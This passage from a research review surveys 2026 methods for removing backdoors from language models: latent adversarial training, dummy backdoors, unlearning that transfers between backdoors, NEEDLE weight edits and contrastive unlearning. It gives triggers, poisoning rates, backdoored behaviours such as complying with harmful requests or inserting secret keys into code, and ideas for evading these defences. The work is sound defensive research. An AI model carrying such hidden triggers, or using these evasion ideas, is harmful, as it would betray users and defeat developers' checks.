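2. It uses projected gradient descent to find the small change to the activations that most favours the harmful answers. It makes this change at four layers spread through the network, and only at the tokens of the prompt.
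3. It keeps the change in place and updates the parameters so that the model prefers the harmless answers anyway.
4. It makes an ordinary update on examples of helpful answers, with no change to the activations, so that the model stays useful.

To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used the loss from direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, it is

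$$\ell(a,b)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(a)}{P_{\text{ref}}(a)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(b)}{P_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)$$

P_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to an answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The second step of the procedure minimises ℓ(r, c), and the third minimises ℓ(c, r).

Suppose β is 1 and the change to the activations makes the harmful answer four times as likely as in the frozen copy, while the harmless answer is as likely as before. Then ℓ(r, c) is −log(4/5), or 0.22, and ℓ(c, r) is −log(1/5), or 1.61. If the change had no effect, both would be 0.69. Because ℓ(c, r) is high, training moves the parameters towards values at which the same change no longer makes the harmful answer more likely.

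### Five models with poisoned human feedback

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers. Each model complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained its own secret phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models for 1,024 steps, in batches of 16, on a separate set of harmless and harmful answers, without using the secret phrases or the answers they triggered.

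In a second version, the defender also used a team's attempts to reconstruct the triggers. The table shows the average score for answers to prompts with the real trigger. The scores come from a reward model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, and higher scores mean safer answers.

| Trigger | Before | Preference training | With latent perturbations | Preference training, guessed triggers | With latent perturbations, guessed triggers |
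|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

In the fifth model, preference training alone strengthened the backdoor. With guessed triggers, the score was −12.74 after preference training alone and 2.43 with latent perturbations. Guessing the triggers added only about 0.5 to 1.1 points to the latent method's scores in the table, so the method does not seem to depend on a good guess.

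The triggers still had some influence, however. After latent training without guesses, the ILoveAppleJuice model scored 3.95 on prompts without the trigger and 0.00 on prompts with it. An average score also does not show how many answers were harmful.

The models mostly lost little general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, they scored between 45.7 and 46.0 per cent after latent training without guessed triggers, compared with about 46.5 per cent after preference training alone. The paper describes the loss as less than one percentage point, but one model's score fell from 46.4 to 44.1 per cent when the training used guessed triggers.

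The method may suppress a behaviour without erasing it. In a separate experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge, then retrained them for up to 20 steps on the same two examples. Retraining closed 59.9 per cent of the gap to the original model when the forgetting stage had used latent perturbations, and 74.7 per cent when it had not. They did not run this test on the backdoored models.

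The defender also needs to know roughly what the backdoor does, because the program has to steer the model towards examples of that behaviour. A set of harmful answers would probably not help against a backdoor that makes a model insert flaws into code. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size. A defender who does not know the trigger can't check whether those choices were good.

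The models learned these five backdoors late in training, and Sheshadri and colleagues do not report what share of the feedback was poisoned. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method would work against a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus. The backdoored models already existed, so the experiment also did not include an attacker who expected the defence.

### Planting a known backdoor and training it away

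In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor in the model, with a trigger they have chosen, and then train it away. If the two backdoors use the same parts of the network, the unknown one should weaken too. Like the simulated poisons for image classifiers, the dummy backdoor stands in for an attack the defender cannot see.

The main experiments concerned backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In the first stage, the defender fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer, and on harmful requests without the word, each with a refusal. In the second stage, the defender fine-tunes it on 200 harmful requests with "BadMagic", each with a refusal. A developer can include the first stage in the main fine-tuning, and someone who has downloaded a finished model can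 run both stages on it.

To find out whether backdoors really share parts of the network, Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger t changes the activations h at each layer ℓ, averaged over a set D of 50 prompts:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(x\oplus t)-h_\ell(x)\big)$$

Here x ⊕ t is the prompt with the trigger added. They compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers, using a similarity score where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. From the middle layers onwards, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two odd strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as a string and a writing style.

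Similar answers could produce similar activations even if the backdoors worked differently. Iwahana and colleagues therefore found strings that made the model comply without any backdoor, and selected 16 prompts on which these strings and both triggers led to nearly the same answers. The activations produced by the two triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled those produced by the strings. The model had learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have led it to use the same parts for both. But the result helps explain how latent adversarial training could work without the trigger, because a search among activations may reach a state that many triggers produce.

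The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests that contained the unknown trigger. In these tests, the defender planted the dummy backdoor after the model had learned the one with the unknown trigger.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
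| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR is a form of latent adversarial training. It searches for a change at one layer that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", then trains the model to refuse despite that change. When the trigger was the random string, BEEAR nearly removed the backdoor but lowered GPT-4o's rating of the model's usefulness from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. CROW slightly perturbs the vectors that represent the prompt and trains the model to keep activations similar between neighbouring layers. Iwahana and colleagues mostly used default settings for the rival methods, so better settings might narrow the gap. Each figure comes from a single run on 99 requests, and any answer without a recognised refusal phrase counted as a successful attack.

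The dummy backdoor worked about as well on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, cutting the unknown backdoor's success rate to at most 3 per cent. Usefulness stayed about the same or rose in most tests, but Mistral lost roughly half a point when the defender planted the dummy afterwards. The method also cut the success rates of three unknown backdoors at once to at most 4 per cent each, and it worked on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

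The method failed when the dummy backdoor and the unknown backdoor caused different behaviours. Training away a dummy that made the model insult the user barely reduced the success of a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim might plant several dummies, but Iwahana and colleagues have not tested this and warn that it could make the model less useful.

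The attacker in these tests used only 200 poisoned examples, but mixed them with about 20,000 clean ones in fine-tuning rather than with billions of words in pretraining. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test an adaptive attack. They suggest an attacker could try to build a backdoor whose trigger changes the activations in an unusual direction, and that removing the dummy might not affect such a backdoor.

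### When removing one backdoor weakens others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) came closer to the case of poisoned pretraining. They studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and gave each up to eight backdoors. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text cheerful or gloomy, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words.

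For most of these backdoors, they resumed pretraining on web text for 50 steps, with 1 per cent of each batch poisoned for each backdoor. A batch held 1,024 sequences, so the model was trained on about 500 poisoned sequences per backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that a number in this range was enough to implant a backdoor that triggers gibberish, but here the poisoned sequences were all in the final 50 steps. The two Gaperon models are an exception, because their developers had already planted the language-switching backdoors during the original pretraining.

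To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 more steps on text in which the trigger was followed by the original continuation. They removed one backdoor at a time, each from a fresh copy of the model, and measured the effect on the others. Training on clean text for the same length of time weakened none of the backdoors.

On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case-changing ones also suppressed the French one, but removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left it almost intact. On the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removing the lower-case one, which the researchers had added later, weakened both. This is direct evidence that removing one backdoor can remove or weaken others planted in pretraining, though the paper does not report how many poisoned documents Gaperon's developers used.

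The fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly. On Llama-3.1-8B, they still appeared almost every time after the researchers had removed a backdoor of another kind. This may matter in practice because an attacker who wants an agent to run one particular command, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, is planting something more like a fixed sentence than a change of language.

Bouger and colleagues explain these differences by comparing what each removal does to the network. For every component, they measure how much removing a backdoor changes its activations on prompts that contain a certain trigger. The distance between two removals is the sum of the differences:

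$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

Here d̄ is the average change in component ℓ. If one removal changes three components by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and another changes them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the distance is 0.2. The measure compares only the size of each component's change, not its direction.

Removing one backdoor generally suppressed another when this distance was small. The rank correlation between the distance and the other backdoor's remaining success rate averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 on the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 on the Gaperon ones. The success rate tended to stay high until the distance dropped below a threshold, then fell sharply. However, a defender cannot use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires prompts with that backdoor's trigger.

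After the removals, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 62.1 and 62.7 per cent on MMLU, slightly below the 62.8 per cent it scored after the same amount of training on clean text.

These results seem to conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that the two backdoors must do the same thing. The triggers may explain the difference. Bouger and colleagues' triggers all had the same form, so the model may have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three words. When they replaced the trigger for cheerful text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. That test is hard to interpret, because these two backdoors had little influence on each other even when their triggers were similar.

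Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant known backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, as a kind of vaccination. They also acknowledge that an attacker could use their findings to design a backdoor that lies far from the common removals, but they did not test such an attack.

### When the defender knows the trigger

A defender who has found the trigger can use a much simpler form of adversarial training: put the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer as usual. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, show that even this can fail. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B to plant backdoors that made the models insult the user, refuse ordinary requests, or insert a secret key into code. Training on prompts with the trigger cut the success rate of the insult and refusal backdoors to 1 per cent or less, but the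 code backdoor still worked between 84 and 91.5 per cent of the time.

The likely reason is that the training prompts were general instructions, not requests for code. The models learned to ignore the trigger when following general instructions but not when writing code. A defender who knows the trigger can therefore still miss the backdoor by training in the wrong context, and one who doesn't know it has to guess both the trigger and the context.

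Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, edits the parameters directly instead of training the model. It runs the model with and without the trigger and computes the average difference in each layer's activations. It then changes the matrices that write to those activations so that they can no longer write in the direction of that difference.

Simply deleting b made one model comply with harmful requests more often, because b overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse. NEEDLE therefore collects four refusal directions in a matrix R and changes each weight matrix W to

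$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b$$

The vector u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. Since b⊤u equals ‖u‖², multiplying W′ by b⊤ gives zero, so the matrix no longer writes along b. Since R⊤u is zero, the edit doesn't change what the matrix writes along the refusal directions. A further small correction makes up for the effects of edits in earlier layers.

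The table shows the average success rate over six backdoors. BD-VAX plants known backdoors in copies of the model, compares how their parameters change, and suppresses the parts they share, so it resembles the dummy-backdoor method.

| Method | Needs the trigger | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
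| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Training on prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE reduced the code backdoor's success rate to zero. Part of its advantage over training on triggered prompts comes from better-chosen data, because Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to estimate the direction b but did not include them in the other method's training data. NEEDLE did worst against the backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests, because that behaviour lies largely within the refusal directions that NEEDLE preserves. On Qwen, this backdoor still worked up to 15.5 per cent of the time. Training on triggered prompts almost eliminated it, but raised the share of harmful answers by about 12 to 19 percentage points.

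CROW has been unreliable. It nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma but reduced the model's measured ability by 14.8 per cent, and it left most of the backdoors working in Qwen. It had hardly any effect in Iwahana and colleagues' tests.

Kim and colleagues studied only backdoors introduced by fine-tuning, and they tested NEEDLE only against published attack methods. An attacker who expected NEEDLE might try to spread the backdoor over several directions, so that removing one would not be enough.

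One common way to remove a backdoor from a text classifier is to train it on poisoned examples to give the attacker's label a lower probability. This training doesn't specify which label should replace it. If a trigger makes a model classify any news story as "sport", the model may learn to classify every story containing the trigger as "business" instead. A test that measures only how often the model chooses the attacker's label would wrongly show that the defence had worked.

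Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. Their loss is

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{pred}}+0.1\,L_{\text{rep}}+0.05\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term of the loss keeps the model accurate on clean text. The second penalises differences between the output probabilities for a text with the trigger and for the same text without it, and the third does the same for the model's internal features. The last keeps the parameters close to their original values. The defender does not need to know the trigger in advance, but does need the poisoned training set. The defender uses a clustering program to look for suspicious examples in that set, then estimates the trigger from what they have in common.

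They tested this on five models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger, and compared it with the best existing method in each case. By their main criteria, it did best in 30 of the 45 combinations. It did badly on some triggers that consist of a sentence structure. In one test with Mistral 7B, the repaired model correctly classified 46.8 per cent of news stories with the trigger, compared with 78.5 per cent for a model trained from scratch on clean data.

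Chapagain and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Their attacker also poisoned 10 per cent of the examples outside the target class, so the clustering program had many similar texts to find. There would be far fewer similar texts to find if an attacker scattered a few hundred documents through a pretraining corpus.
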